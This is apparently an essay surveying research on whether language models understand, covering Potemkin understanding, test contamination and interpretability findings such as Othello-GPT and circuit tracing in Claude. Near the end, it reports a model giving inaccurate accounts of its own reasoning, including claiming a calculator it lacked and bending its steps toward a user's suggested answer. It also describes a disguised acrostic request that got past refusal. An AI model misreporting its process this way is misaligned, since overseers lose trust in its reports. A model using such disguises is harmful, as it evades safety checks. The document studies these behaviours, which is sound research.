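*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a few consistent ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way. A teacher can therefore detect the mistake with a few questions, without asking about every possible haiku.

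They make this precise as follows. Take all the strings of text that are relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An *interpretation* is a function f that gives each string a 1 if it counts as valid and a 0 if it doesn't. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. A *keystone* is a smallest set of strings S such that, for any interpretation f that a person might have,

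if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

Nobody who gets the keystone questions right has misunderstood the concept. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it gets the keystone questions right but its interpretation of the concept is wrong. The name comes from Potemkin villages, which were facades with nothing behind them.

Suppose that people only ever misunderstand haikus in two ways. Some think the pattern is 5-8-5, and others think any poem of three lines will do. We ask whether each of three poems is a haiku:

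| Interpretation | A 5-8-5 poem | A 5-7-5 poem about a frog | A 5-7-5 poem about a train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | No | Yes | Yes |
| Person who expects 5-8-5 | Yes | No | No |
| Person who accepts any three lines | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| System that wants 5-7-5 and a frog | No | Yes | No |

For people, the first poem is a keystone by itself, because both kinds of mistaken person get it wrong. The system in the last row gets it right but misunderstands haikus in a way that no person does. An exam designed around human mistakes is therefore certain to work for models only if models make the same kinds of mistakes.

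### Explaining a concept and using it

To find out whether they do, Mancoridis and colleagues took definitions as their keystones. If a person can define a concept clearly, they argue, we trust that person to be able to use it. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts: twelve literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and eleven psychological biases. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. The researchers then looked at how often a model that had defined a concept correctly failed to use it:

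| Task | Example | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say whether two words form a near rhyme | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Generate | Construct a game in which one player has a strategy that is always best | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a section missing | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is twice the models' actual error rate. A model that guessed would classify half of the examples correctly, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 stand for guessing. The models also differed, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet failing 23% of the generation tasks and Qwen2-VL failing 62%.

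In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete a poem in this scheme, it chose a word that didn't rhyme, then correctly judged that it didn't. Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give this combination of answers.

The researchers suspected that the models' ideas of a concept were inconsistent, not just slightly wrong. So they asked each model to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked it, in a separate conversation, whether what it had produced was an example. On a scale where 0 is perfect agreement and 1 is no better than chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.61. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, scored only 0.03 and 0.04.

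o3-mini did worse on a second automatic test. When a model answered a benchmark question correctly, the researchers had it write five related questions, answer them and then grade its answers. They also had it write slightly wrong answers to grade, in case it approved everything. In one case, Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected its own answer. The average failure rate across all the models was 0.62, on the scale where 1 means guessing, and o3-mini scored 0.66. The researchers call the failure rate a lower bound because the test doesn't count cases where a model wrongly approves its own mistake.

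### Doubts about the Potemkin results

A definition may not be a keystone even for people. Students often learn definitions by heart and then can't apply them. *Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024) quotes two writers on education, Grant Wiggins and Jay McTighe, who warn teachers not to confuse understanding with knowing "the right answer when prompted". Mancoridis and colleagues accept that we might want to see a student apply the quadratic formula a few times before we trust her definition, so they also tried counting only cases where the model had classified several examples correctly as well. This improved performance on further examples only modestly, so the gap isn't entirely due to using definitions as the test.

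We would also need to know how often people fail the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that no one who understood the concept would make, but these examples are weaker evidence than scores from people who took the whole test would be. Some tasks were also hard to mark. For the psychological biases, models read posts from an online forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists voted on whether each post showed a given bias. A person who understands the bias might disagree with the majority.

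The formal definition is also very strict, because a single wrong answer is enough to make a model's interpretation differ from f\*. Someone can understand a concept and still make a mistake in applying it, as when a poet who knows what a haiku is miscounts the syllables in one line.

These doubts limit what we can conclude from the exact rates, but they don't explain how a model could produce a bad rhyme and immediately recognise it as one. The results are good evidence that the models of 2024 and early 2025 could explain many ideas they couldn't reliably use. We can't infer from them how often today's models do this, because reasoning models had already become much more consistent on one of the two automatic tests, though they still did badly on the other.

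### The argument from brittle performance

A student does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on tests set by other teachers. The tutor will start to wonder whether she memorised the answers. Sceptics often reason in this way about models, and Grzankowski and colleagues set out the argument in three steps:

1. If a model has some ability, it should succeed on every type of task for which that ability is enough.
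2. The model fails at a task of this type.
3. So we should be less confident that the model has the ability, since the ability no longer best explains its successes.

They agree that this can be a good argument, but the word "enough" matters because a task may also require something else. Linguists and psychologists distinguish *competence*, what a system can represent and work out, from *performance*, what it does on a particular occasion. A tired or distracted person may perform badly without losing any competence.

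For example, models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as individual letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a problem with eyesight rather than with thinking. Mitchell reports a similar result from 2024. Small models gave higher probabilities to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones, but did badly when researchers asked them to judge the grammar, because the question added a difficulty unrelated to grammar.

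The same might be true of some of the Potemkin results. Haikus, sonnets, near rhymes and metrical feet all depend on how words sound, and a model trained on text has no direct access to those sounds. A model could therefore understand what a rhyme is and still be bad at finding one. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the models also did poorly on game theory and psychological biases.

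People also make errors that don't show a lack of ability. If someone studies a list containing "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", they often remember confidently that "sleep" was on it, even when it wasn't. And when people hear the question "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", many answer "two", although the ark was Noah's. They know the story, but the question sounds so familiar that they answer before checking it.

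Grzankowski and colleagues use this to explain how models handled an old riddle. A father and son are in a car crash that kills the father. The surgeon sees the boy and says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The expected answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models kept giving this answer when someone changed the riddle to have the mother die instead, or to stress that the surgeon was a man. One user concluded that AI was still at the stage of "pure regurgitation", but people make a similar error about Moses.

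The comparison shows that a system able to reason can still make this kind of mistake. A system that merely repeated familiar answers would make it too, so the comparison doesn't establish that the models could reason. To help tell which kind of system a model is, a tester could ask it to reread the altered riddle and check who died. A person who was misled about Moses will usually see the error once somebody points it out.

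### When the questions are in the training text

A test's questions may also have been in the model's training text. Researchers call such a test contaminated, and Mitchell says this seems to happen rather often. Outsiders can rarely prove it, because developers seldom publish their training data. The safest remedy is to write new questions.

Changing only the characters' names in a false-belief story like the Sally-Anne test would not make it new enough to test understanding, because a model could answer by recalling the old version. Computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls this approximate retrieval, where the model fills in the answer from similar questions and answers without having the general ability the test is meant to measure. A different story, with several characters who believe different things, would be a better test. Some similarity to earlier material must be acceptable,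 or we would have to discount the results of every student who had practised on past papers. Grzankowski and colleagues say sceptics should be able to specify how much novelty is enough, but admit that the question is murky.

It is also unclear how finely to define an ability. People usually feel uncomfortable when they find evidence against something they believe. If we include this discomfort in the definition of belief, a model may fail to count as having beliefs merely because it lacks the feeling. If we define belief very broadly, a chess computer may have beliefs. Similarly, a sceptic who thinks understanding haikus requires counting syllables accurately will find many more failures than one who requires only knowledge of the syllable rule. Either definition may be reasonable, but testers should choose one before they see the results.

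### New problems in 2026

Models have recently done very well on problems written to be new. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. When it came out in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 and had then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The two sets differ, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but the improvement is far too large for the corrections to explain.

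Scores rose even faster on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's set of unfamiliar puzzle games. The best model scored 0.5% in March 2026. By September, Astra had reached 62.7% in the minimal setup and 99.9% in a setup that preserved its intermediate reasoning.

Some successes are on problems that nobody had solved before. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) describes how Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve Erdős Problem #1196, which had been open for sixty years. ChatGPT supplied the main idea, and mathematicians checked it.

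These results are strong evidence against the models having remembered the answers. There was no written solution to the Erdős problem to memorise. The results also count against the idea that a model is an enormous ELIZA, at least in mathematics, because it is hard to see how rules about wording could produce a valid proof that no one has seen. A sceptic can still suggest that a model interpolates among thousands of similar proofs, but would have to explain how this differs from what mathematicians do.

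Other explanations remain possible. Developers may have trained a model on many games or problems of the same general kind, so a high score would show less about how it would handle something completely different. We also usually hear about the open problems a model solved and not about those it failed to solve. The proofs are still valid, but they are a poor guide to how reliably the model produces such ideas.

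Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate the difference between competence and performance. The model scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% when the software kept more of its earlier reasoning. So at least part of the first shortfall came from how much of that reasoning the model could still use. From the lower score alone, we might have concluded that it couldn't work out the rules of the remaining games. A person would also do worse on a long puzzle if she couldn't look back at most of her notes.

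Hector Zenil of King's College London and his colleagues designed a test of how well models find the pattern behind a sequence and predict what comes next. Some newer models did worse on it than older ones, according to Nautilus. Even when a model succeeds at mathematics or puzzle games, that is weak evidence that it understands what Ana is asking about the soup.

### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think we should expect some systems to solve research problems and still make mistakes that a child wouldn't. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and call it more general if it can achieve a wider range of goals in a wider range of environments. There are too many goals and environments to combine into one score, and no correct way to weight them. They call an intelligence "familiar"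 if it works as ours does and "strange" if it doesn't. A strange intelligence can be much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others, even within one subject.

The same test result can therefore show different things about a person and a machine. In rich countries, IQ tests often predict how well people will do in school and at work, but IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* warns that AI abilities don't go together in the same way. For example, a person who solves the puzzles in an IQ test can probably also follow a recipe, but we can't assume the same of a machine that solves them.

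Chilson and Schwitzgebel also apply their view to image classifiers, programs that label what a picture shows. A change too small for people to notice can make these programs mislabel a picture. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. This counts against critics who took the errors to show that the programs have no grasp of what they label. People have blind spots too, and we don't take optical illusions as proof that we lack general intelligence.

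They conclude that a bizarre failure on one task doesn't by itself refute the claim that a system has general intelligence, and that success on one kind of task doesn't establish it. This complicates both OpenAI's claim that we have entered the era of artificial general intelligence, reported in Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, and attempts to refute such claims by collecting chatbot mistakes.

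To keep "strange" from becoming an excuse for any failure, we can ask for an account of the strangeness that predicts where failures will occur. Mitchell describes a study of GPT-4 that gave such an account. The researchers reasoned that a system trained to predict text should make more errors when the correct answer is an unusual string of words, even if the task is no harder, and they found that GPT-4 did.

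Leyton-Brown and Shoham are less forgiving of bizarre mistakes. They define understanding of a subject by two conditions on a system's answers to questions about it, with each answer scored from 0 to 1:

- The average score must reach a passing grade, such as 0.7.
- The probability of a ridiculous answer, one that scores 0, must be tiny, for example below 0.001.

"I don't know" scores badly as an answer to "What is 1 + 1?" but very well as an answer to a famous unsolved problem. By this standard, the models of 2024 were judged to understand only very narrow subjects, such as capital cities.

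Checking the second condition takes many questions. If a model gives a ridiculous answer to one question in 1,000, a test of 100 random questions will miss the problem about 90% of the time. A tester would need about 3,000 random questions with no ridiculous answers to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. Leyton-Brown and Shoham hope to need fewer questions by asking for explanations, because someone who can explain an answer can presumably answer many similar questions. The Potemkin results suggest that this isn't a safe assumption for models.

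Their definition also depends entirely on answers, so Block's conversation machine could satisfy it. They accept this kind of consequence because they think a concept has no meaning beyond its observable effects. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could object that a ridiculous answer is one that seems ridiculous *to us*. Still, someone who relies on a system for medical advice has good reason to care about rare and absurd mistakes, whether or not those mistakes show a lack of understanding.

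### What makes a test informative

We can learn more from a test when:

- the tester has named a rival explanation that predicts a different result;
- neither the questions nor close copies of them were in the training text;
- people who understand the subject pass in the same format;
- the questions are a random sample from a stated range, large enough to catch rare mistakes;
- the tester repeats the questions and rewords them;
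- the model has to use an idea as well as explain it;
- the tester describes the software around the model and reports the mistakes along with the score.

Mitchell's six principles for testing machines, drawn mainly from research on animals and babies, include many of these points. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) presents her as denying that AI thinks or reasons as humans do, but applying her principles would also reveal when a test was unfair to a machine.

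Mitchell thinks the search for rival explanations may matter most, and her example is a dispute over whether babies prefer those who help others. In a 2007 experiment, babies watched a wooden shape try to climb a hill. One puppet helped it up and another pushed it down. Afterwards nearly all the babies reached for the helper, and the researchers concluded that babies do prefer those who help. In 2012, another group noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top. When they made it bounce at the bottom instead, after the other puppet had pushed it down, the babies tended to choose that puppet. The first group replied in 2015 that the new puppet shows had made the climber's goal harder to see. In 2024, a study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell says this sort of exchange is common in psychology but rare in AI, where researchers usually report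 a score without testing other explanations for it.

Mitchell and Martha Lewis tested a claim that GPT-3 was as good as people at analogies. In one problem, abc changes to abd, and the solver must say what pqrs should change to. Mitchell and Lewis rewrote such problems with an alphabet in a different order, or with symbols such as % in place of letters. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models did much worse. The people's scores rule out the possibility that the new problems were harder for everyone.

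A correct answer can also come from the wrong rule. Mitchell's group gave o3 and two other reasoning models puzzles in which coloured grids change according to a hidden rule, and asked for both the new grid and the rule. When the models got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of the models' rules concerned the numbers that stood for colours in the text version, which people never saw. When the models received the puzzles as pictures, they sometimes stated the right rule but got the grid wrong, for example by misjudging its size.

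A model's stated rule is only a first clue to how it reached its answer, even though the stated rules nearly always matched the grids that the models produced. Some differences in procedure don't show up in answers. With the three systems that check for an even number of 1s, a longer row would expose the lookup table, but no row would distinguish the system that counts from the one that flips a bit, so we would have to look inside them to find out which is which.

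## What researchers have found inside models

An engineer can find out whether a system counts the 1s in a row or flips a bit by stopping it partway and looking at what it has stored. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to work out what procedure a trained network follows, do much the same with language models. Their task is harder because a language model contains far more numbers, and nobody has labelled them.

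In *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, Grzankowski (2024) argues that we need this kind of research to judge whether a model is intelligent. He is responding to researchers at Microsoft who gave GPT-4 tests inspired by psychology and reported "sparks" of general intelligence. Like Maudlin, he thinks that what we can infer from a creature's behaviour depends partly on what we know about its origins and brain. For a language model, he says, we have to find out what its internal states represent and how it uses them.

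### Reading, altering and tracing

A language model processes text in layers. For each token, it keeps a long list of numbers, and every layer reads this list and adds to it. Within a layer, parts called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and another part combines and processes the information in the list. After the last layer, the model turns the list into a probability distribution over the next token.

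To read something from these lists, researchers train a probe, a small separate program that predicts a fact about the input from the numbers alone. Suppose they want to know whether a model registers that a text is about soup. They run it on many texts, some about soup and some not, and record the list x at one layer. They then look for a list of weights w and a constant b such that

w · x + b

is above zero for texts about soup and below zero for the others. Here w · x means multiplying each number in x by its weight and adding up the results. If the formula also works on new texts, the numbers carry information about whether a text is about soup.

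But the model may not use this information. Suppose the counting system also recorded the first digit but never used that record to produce its answer. A probe could still read the record perfectly. We would discover that it was unused only by changing it and seeing that the answer stayed the same. If we instead change the running total from 2 to 3 after the digits 101, the final 1 brings the total to 4, and the system wrongly answers "yes" for 1011. This shows that the answer depends on the total. Changing a state therefore gives stronger evidence that the system uses it than reading it does, especially when researchers predict the specific answer that results, because damaging almost any part of a system will change its output somehow.

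Researchers also trace which parts of a model contribute to an answer. They can switch off a component and measure what the model loses (ablation), or map the steps behind a single answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Because a single neuron in such a model often takes part in many unrelated tasks, the researchers trained a more readable replacement for part of the model, made of "features" that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as Texas or a rhyme. For each prompt, they graphed which features strengthened or weakened others, then tested the graph by altering features in the original model.

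The researchers got satisfying insight from the graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They chose their published examples from the successes, so the examples show that certain mechanisms exist but not how common they are.

### Othello-GPT and its hidden board

Some of the clearest evidence comes from the board game Othello, in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times during a game, so a list of moves doesn't directly show what the board looks like.

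Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to continue lists of Othello moves such as "E3, D3, C5". They never gave it the rules or showed it a board. After it had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. Memorised games can't explain this. When the researchers left out of the training data every game that opened with C5, about a quarter of all possible games, the error rate on unseen games was still only 0.02%.

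They then trained probes to detect whether each square was black, white or empty. Probes that used a simple formula like the one for soup got at least 20% of the squares wrong, while more flexible probes got as few as 1.7% wrong. A flexible probe might compute the board from a record of the moves, but flexible probes got about a quarter of the squares wrong on an untrained network. Most of the flexible probes' accuracy therefore came from something the trained network had learned.

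Next, the researchers adjusted the network's internal numbers until the probe read one square differently, and let the network continue. If it was using this board, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered one. They counted as errors both the illegal moves it predicted and the legal moves it missed. Its predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the altered board without the adjustment and 0.12 with it. The method worked equally well for boards that legal play could never produce, averaging 0.06 errors. This last result is hard to explain by patterns in the training games, because none of those games could have led to such a board.

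Kenneth Li, the lead researcher, compares Othello-GPT to a crow that listens through a window while two friends call out their Othello moves. The crow starts calling out legal moves itself, and the friends find seeds on its perch arranged like their board. They rearrange some seeds, and the crow calls out a move that is legal only in the new arrangement.

The simple probes had failed because they were trained to detect whether a disc was black or white. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is, so "mine" and "yours" swap after every move. Simple probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified up to 99.6% of the squares correctly. The researchers could also change a disc's recorded owner by adding a single fixed list of numbers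 at each layer, after which the network's predictions contained an average of only 0.10 errors.

Nanda and colleagues also found that the network's internal board doesn't explain everything the network does. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes worked out the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common as the game went on. Few squares are empty by then, and each is more likely to be a legal move, so a simpler rule may be enough. But altering the internal board still changed the moves in these late positions, so the network seems to use the board as well.

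The network seems to work out the board using many local rules, whereas a person would apply one rule for trapping discs everywhere. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the 2024 research that found these rules. For example, one neuron responds when a player has just played A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, and it marks B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. The neuron doesn't respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and it sometimes responds when it shouldn't, so later layers have to correct the result. Other neurons track how far the game has progressed and favour moves that are more often legal at that stage. The researchers' best guess was that the network doesn't also use one compact method, but they couldn't rule it out.

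In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) report that larger and newer models trained on Othello also develop similar internal boards. They take this to suggest that language models could represent complicated environments through abstract, systematic reasoning. The evidence for an internal board is strong, but the local rules suggest that a network can build an accurate one without much abstraction.

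### From memorised sums to a general method

Another small network did find a general method. In a 2023 study that Beckmann and Queloz describe, Neel Nanda and a different group trained a one-layer transformer on addition that wraps around, as on a clock. On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. Their version had 113 numbers, so 55 + 71 was 126 − 113, or 13. They gave the network example sums but not the rule.

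The network soon answered every training sum correctly but still did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this sudden improvement "grokking". To see what had changed, the researchers took the network at different points in training and switched off either the parts that carried out the general method or everything else. They found that the network first memorised the sums, then gradually built the general method alongside them, and finally lost the memorised answers. Accuracy on new sums jumped in this last stage, when the general method was already in place.

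In this real case, two procedures produced the same answers. The network answered the training sums correctly both early and late in training, but it recalled the answers at first and later calculated them. Unlike with the two even-number systems, new questions were enough to reveal the difference.

The general method treats numbers as positions on a circle:

1. The network turns each number into an angle. On a circle where 113 steps make one full turn, 55 is about 175° and 71 is about 226°.
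2. It combines the angles using the standard trigonometric formulas for adding them. The result is a turn of about 401°, which is the same position as 41°, or 13 steps.
3. It scores every possible answer by how close it is to this position. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for the opposite side of the circle.

A single circle isn't precise enough, because the answer 14 scores almost as well as 13. The network therefore repeats the calculation on circles where the numbers go round several times. Three circles are enough to illustrate the idea:

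| Possible answer | Score when the numbers go round once | Twice | 30 times | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.99 | −0.10 | 1.9 |
| 70 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.7 |

Each wrong answer scores well on some circles, but only 13 scores perfectly on all of them. The trained network combined five circles.

The researchers got this result reliably only when they added a penalty for large parameters, which worked against keeping the memorised answers. Without such a penalty, training does less to change a network that already answers every training question correctly. Large language models train on much more varied material and can memorise many more answers, so we can't assume that they make the same transition on every subject.

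### Tracing single answers in Claude

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have relied on how often "Austin" appears near "Dallas" and "capital", or it might have first identified the state as Texas and then found the capital of Texas. The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". It also showed a more direct path from Dallas to Austin.

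To test whether Claude used Texas as an intermediate step, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. Claude then answered "Sacramento", though the prompt still mentioned Dallas. The answer therefore depended on something inside the model that functioned as a fact about which state Dallas is in.

Although the model outputs one token at a time, it also sometimes prepares several words ahead. Given a line of verse ending in "grab it", it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and altering them there changed how the line ended. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

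In another case, researchers gave the model a disguised request in which the first letters of four words spelled "bomb". The model wrote "BOMB", but it had worked out the letters separately and had not combined them into a representation of a bomb. Each letter raised the probability of outputs containing it, and about one time in ten the model produced something like "BOMBO" instead. It failed to refuse the request at first, partly because nothing inside it yet represented what the request was about. Someone who saw only the word "BOMB" would reasonably have assumed that the model had understood the message.

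When Claude computes 36 + 59, one path estimates the sum at about 92. Other paths work out how the sum ends, including one that determines that the last digit is 5. Together, the paths favour 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the one, then add the tens. The graph showed no such process. The two probably differ because the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations but learned to do addition in whatever way helped it predict the answers.

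Models' written reasoning can also be accurate. When Claude needed the square root of 0.64 to solve a problem, the graph showed that it computed the square root of 64. When it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't work out, it wrote that it had used a calculator. It had no calculator and apparently guessed. In another case, the user suggested an answer, and the model adjusted its steps to arrive at it. We need evidence from inside the model to know when its account of its process is accurate.

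### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to argue that language models can have three kinds of understanding. They start from the common view among philosophers that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. The first kind, understanding a concept, connects different appearances of one thing. The second, understanding the state of the world, connects concepts into facts. The third, understanding a principle, connects many facts under one rule.

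In 2024, Anthropic researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that represents the Golden Gate Bridge. It became active for the bridge's name and descriptions in several languages, and for pictures of the bridge. Its strongest activity was specific to this bridge, so it wasn't a feature for bridges or landmarks in general. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

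The feature meets two reasonable tests, because it responds to the same thing under many descriptions and affects what the model writes. But the experiment set the feature to ten times its maximum, far outside normal operation, so it shows what the feature can do more clearly than what it usually does. The method for finding such features is also controversial. A model seems to store more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap, so researchers train a second network to separate them. Critics have shown that this second network can sometimes split one concept into several or pick up statistical accidents. The tests on new inputs and the effect on the output make an accident unlikely for the bridge feature.

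Learned connections inside a model can represent facts by linking one concept to another, as when features for the Golden Gate Bridge activate one for San Francisco. If the bridge features respond to pictures and descriptions as well as the name, the link is more than an association between two particular words. Othello-GPT also tracks facts that change, updating its internal representation of the board after every move. This is an even better example, because altering one square in that representation changes which moves are legal elsewhere, and the network's predictions change accordingly.

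Beckmann and Queloz's best example of understanding a principle is the network that learned to add on a circle. They contrast it with a simpler mechanism called an induction head, which completes repeated sequences. If "Michael" was followed by "Jordan" earlier in a text, the induction head raises the probability of "Jordan" after the next "Michael". This works for any two tokens, even random ones, but Beckmann and Queloz don't count it as understanding a principle because it doesn't explain or connect any facts. They do count the circle method, because one rule gives the answer to every sum, including sums that weren't in the network's training data.

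I think this last claim is the most doubtful. A pocket calculator also uses one rule for every sum, and few people would say that it understands addition. Beckmann and Queloz can reply that the network discovered its method from examples, whereas engineers built the calculator's method into it. But that is only a difference in how the method was acquired, and a copy of the finished network written by hand would add in exactly the same way. The network also can't use its method for anything else, such as working out what day it will be in ten days. Following a principle is more than memorising answers, but a person who understands a principle can usually also recognise new situations where it applies.

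They accept part of this point. The network's method is fixed once training ends, and they distinguish this "crystallised" understanding from the "fluid" ability to find a new principle for an unfamiliar problem. They wrote that language models usually found such problems hard. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar puzzle games in 2026 suggest that this is no longer true of the best models, though we can't tell from a score how a model found the rules.

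### Good predictions without the expected structure

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues examined how several language models do ordinary arithmetic. They concluded that the models combine many narrow rules, which the researchers call a bag of heuristics, rather than recalling memorised answers or following one general method. For example, some parts of a model respond when the answer falls within a certain range, and others when it leaves a certain remainder after division by a particular number. Together, the rules usually favour the right answer, although no single rule gives it.

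Kantamneni and Tegmark give a more orderly account in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a spiral that combines circles with a straight line, and that altering this representation affected addition and subtraction. They propose that the models add by rotating the helix, much as the small network did on its circles. The two accounts overlap, since a remainder is a position on a circle, but they differ on whether the parts form a single method. Whether such experiments can identify one procedure at all is a separate question.

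In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and his colleagues tested whether a model that predicts planets' orbits has learned the law behind them. They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' future positions very accurately, then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. This should have been easy if the model had learned something like Newton's law of gravity. But its force predictions were poor, and the formula the researchers fitted to them made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

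This is a serious problem for Sutskever's claim that predicting well means understanding the reality behind the data, because the model predicted the orbits well without finding the cause that explains them. It may still have learned something true but less general. Astronomers could predict the planets' positions long before Newton, and we wouldn't say they understood nothing about how planets move. A model may also contain a principle that a small amount of further training doesn't make use of.

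Akarsh Kumar and colleagues make a related point about pictures in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, also from 2025. They compared two kinds of small network that draw the same image, such as a skull. One kind came from a website where people had bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they found interesting. The researchers trained the other kind with the usual method to reproduce the finished picture. The outputs looked almost identical, but the networks behaved very differently when the researchers changed one parameter at a time. A single change in the bred network could open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while changes in the trained network tended to distort several parts of the picture at once.

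Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it splits up what belongs together, and entangled, because it mixes up what should be separate. They suggest that large language models may have the same fault, which would make it harder for them to learn new things or be creative. This is a hypothesis, since they studied small networks that each draw one picture. A language model has to produce many kinds of text, so reusing what it has learned would help it more. But the study shows that one network can be organised well and another badly even when their output is the same, and that we may notice the difference only when we change something in the networks.

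### Calling an answer understood

Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a language model is a "motley mix" of mechanisms, in which memorised passages and shallow shortcuts work alongside concepts, facts and principles. Several mechanisms usually contribute to the same answer. Given the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path responds to "plays" and "sport" and raises the probability of every sport, while another responds to Jordan's name and raises the probability of basketball.

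A 2025 study by Jack Merullo and colleagues suggests that researchers can partly separate these mechanisms. They measured which of a model's parameters mattered across many inputs and which mattered only in a few cases. When they removed the second group, the model largely lost its ability to recite passages and answer factual questions from memory, but it mostly kept its ability to reason logically and answer questions about a text it was given. So at least some of what a model does with a new text doesn't depend on the parameters it uses to recall memorised answers.

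A model can contain a sound mechanism and still answer wrongly because other mechanisms outweigh it. Some models have a mechanism that follows the logical form of an argument, whatever it is about. But other mechanisms respond to how plausible the sentences are, so these models are more likely to accept a valid argument about apples and fruit than an equally valid one that concludes that some apples are institutions. People make this mistake too. Beckmann and Queloz think that people are better at noticing when they are relying on plausibility and overriding it, and that we therefore have more reason to trust a person who usually gets such questions right than a model that does.

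If this picture is correct, "Does the model understand?" is too general a question. Claude answered the question about Dallas partly by using the fact that Dallas is in Texas, but it produced "BOMB" from letters it hadn't yet put together. It seems reasonable to say a model has understood a question to the extent that its answer depends on internal states that represent what the question is about, and changes in the right way when those states change. By this standard, the same model can understand one question and not another, and an answer can rest partly on understanding and partly on a shortcut.

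The Dallas experiment comes close to the kind of test Titus asked for, and an explanation based on meaning seems to do better here than one based on word statistics. The fact that "Austin" often appears near "Dallas" can explain the original answer, but it doesn't predict that replacing one internal state will make the model answer "Sacramento". The experiment can't rule out that the states track only how people use the words "Texas" and "California". It shows that the model uses connections between places and capitals, but not that its states refer to the places themselves.

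The experiment would not change Searle's view that no program is enough for understanding. It is relevant evidence for anyone who thinks that understanding depends on the kind of process that produces an answer, but only about the questions that researchers have traced. The model might answer a slightly different question about Dallas mostly by using the shortcut, and its answer could look just as good.

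## Whether a model's internal process can be identified with certainty

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, ask what a science of the mind would still have to explain if researchers could record everything in a brain and change any of it at will. Researchers are close to this position with language models, since anyone who has a model's files can read every weight and alter every internal state.

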